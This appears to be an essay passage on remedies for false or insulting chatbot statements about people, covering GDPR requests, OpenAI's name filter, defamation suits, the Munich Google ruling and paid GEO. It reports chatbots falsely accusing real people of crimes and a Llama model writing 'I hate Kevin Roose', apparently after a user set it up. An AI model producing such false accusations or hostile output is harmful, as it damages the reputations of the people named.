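Someone who finds a false statement in a chatbot's answer can start by checking its source. If the chatbot cites a web page that contains the error, the page's owner may correct it, and the chatbot's answer may improve the next time it retrieves the page. This is usually the fastest and cheapest remedy. It fails when the page is accurate but the chatbot has misread it, or when the claim comes from the model's weights.

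In Europe the person can also write to the company behind the chatbot. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, to have personal data erased. Van Lynden (2026) argues in *AI Right to Be Forgotten* that these rights apply to each AI provider separately. He founded MediaMaze, a Dutch reputation firm that files such requests for clients. He explains that when Google hides an article from searches for a person's name, ChatGPT may still find it through its own index or have learned about it in training. By November 2026, OpenAI had a dedicated route for erasure requests, but Google had none for Gemini or AI Mode.

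In MediaMaze's experience, AI providers often require the person to open an account and often miss the one-month deadline for a reply. The firm has handled more than 600 right-to-be-forgotten requests, but that number includes requests to search engines. Because van Lynden does not say in his description how many AI providers agreed to erase anything, it is weak evidence of how often requests succeed, though it is good evidence that the process is slow.

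Erasure is also hard to carry out, because a model has no file on the person to delete. A company can train the model further or, as OpenAI has done, put a filter between the model and the user. In December 2024 Benj Edwards, whom Bing had called a liar the year before, reported in Ars Technica that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names. They included Jonathan Turley and Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convict. The filter blocked the false claims, but also every true statement about them and any answer about other people with the same names. This could harm a columnist, who depends on having readers, more than an insult would.

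The next step is to complain to a regulator. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. By then ChatGPT had started searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the falsehood might still be in the model.

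Binns and Edwards (2025), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, compare libel law with rights to erasure and correction. They consider libel a possible but not ideal remedy, because the law differs between countries and focuses on damages rather than on preventing the next false answer. They think erasure and correction may offer more meaningful protection, but raise the question of whether either is technically feasible.

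Defamation suits have produced mixed results. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Walters could not show any loss. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely said he was at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and made him an adviser on bias in AI, so no court ruled on his claim.

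A Munich court went further in 2026, in a case described in The Batch's *AI Overviews Land Google In Hot Water*. When people searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the AI Overview answered yes and described dubious business practices. It had confused the two companies with others. The court treated the answer as Google's own statement rather than a search result and ordered Google to stop, under threat of fines of up to $285,000. Google plans to appeal.

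Warnings about errors helped OpenAI in the Walters case, but the Munich court was not persuaded by Google's argument that people know they should check AI answers, partly because the cited sources didn't support the claims. A search user who sees a confident "Yes" above the results has less reason for doubt than a journalist who already suspects that the chatbot is making things up. If other courts follow Munich, companies will take correction requests more seriously, because they will know that ignoring one could lead to a lawsuit.

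### Why an insult is harder to challenge

None of these remedies would have done much for Roose. Llama's rant ended "I hate Kevin Roose", and no fact about Roose would make that sentence false. By contrast, O'Brien could respond to Bing's claim that he had committed a murder by showing that he hadn't, or at least that the evidence for it did not exist.

American defamation law depends on this distinction. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provably false before a media defendant can be liable for it. Calling a statement an opinion is not a complete defense, since "in my opinion, he is a murderer" implies a fact. But "I hate him" and Gemini's remark about Roose's sensationalism imply almost no facts.

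The accusation that Roose manipulated Sydney falls in between. It refers to something he did, but the whole conversation is public, so readers can decide for themselves whether asking a chatbot about its shadow self was manipulation. A court would probably treat "manipulated" as a judgment on known facts.

As a public figure, Roose would also have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A language model has no state of mind for a court to examine, so he would need to show what people at the company knew. They could hardly have known about one rant in advance, especially when a user had apparently set up the conversation to make the model write as Sydney. A company would find it harder to plead ignorance if its chatbot kept repeating a false accusation after a complaint.

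European data protection law has a similar gap. A person can ask a company to correct a wrong date of birth or a false conviction, but "I hate Kevin Roose" makes no factual claim about him that could be corrected. A person can also request erasure, which doesn't require the data to be false, but the company could answer that the public has an interest in discussing a well-known journalist's work. German law prohibits some pure insults but gives wide protection to criticism of a published column.

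| Remedy | Bing's murder claim about O'Brien | "I hate Kevin Roose" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the source page | Works if a page contains the error | No factual error to correct |
| Data protection request | Strong case for correction where the law applies | Correction doesn't fit, erasure uncertain |
| Defamation suit | Provably false, though harm and fault may be hard to show | Very weak in the United States |
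| Paid GEO | An accurate page may help if the chatbot retrieves it | May soften a search chatbot, but cannot reach a base model without web access |

This leaves GEO as the main practical option for people who dislike how a chatbot describes them, which may partly explain why its customers include individuals as well as brands. People have at least some legal claim on the company over a false accusation, but if a description is merely unfair, they can mostly just ignore it, answer it in public or pay someone to try to improve it.
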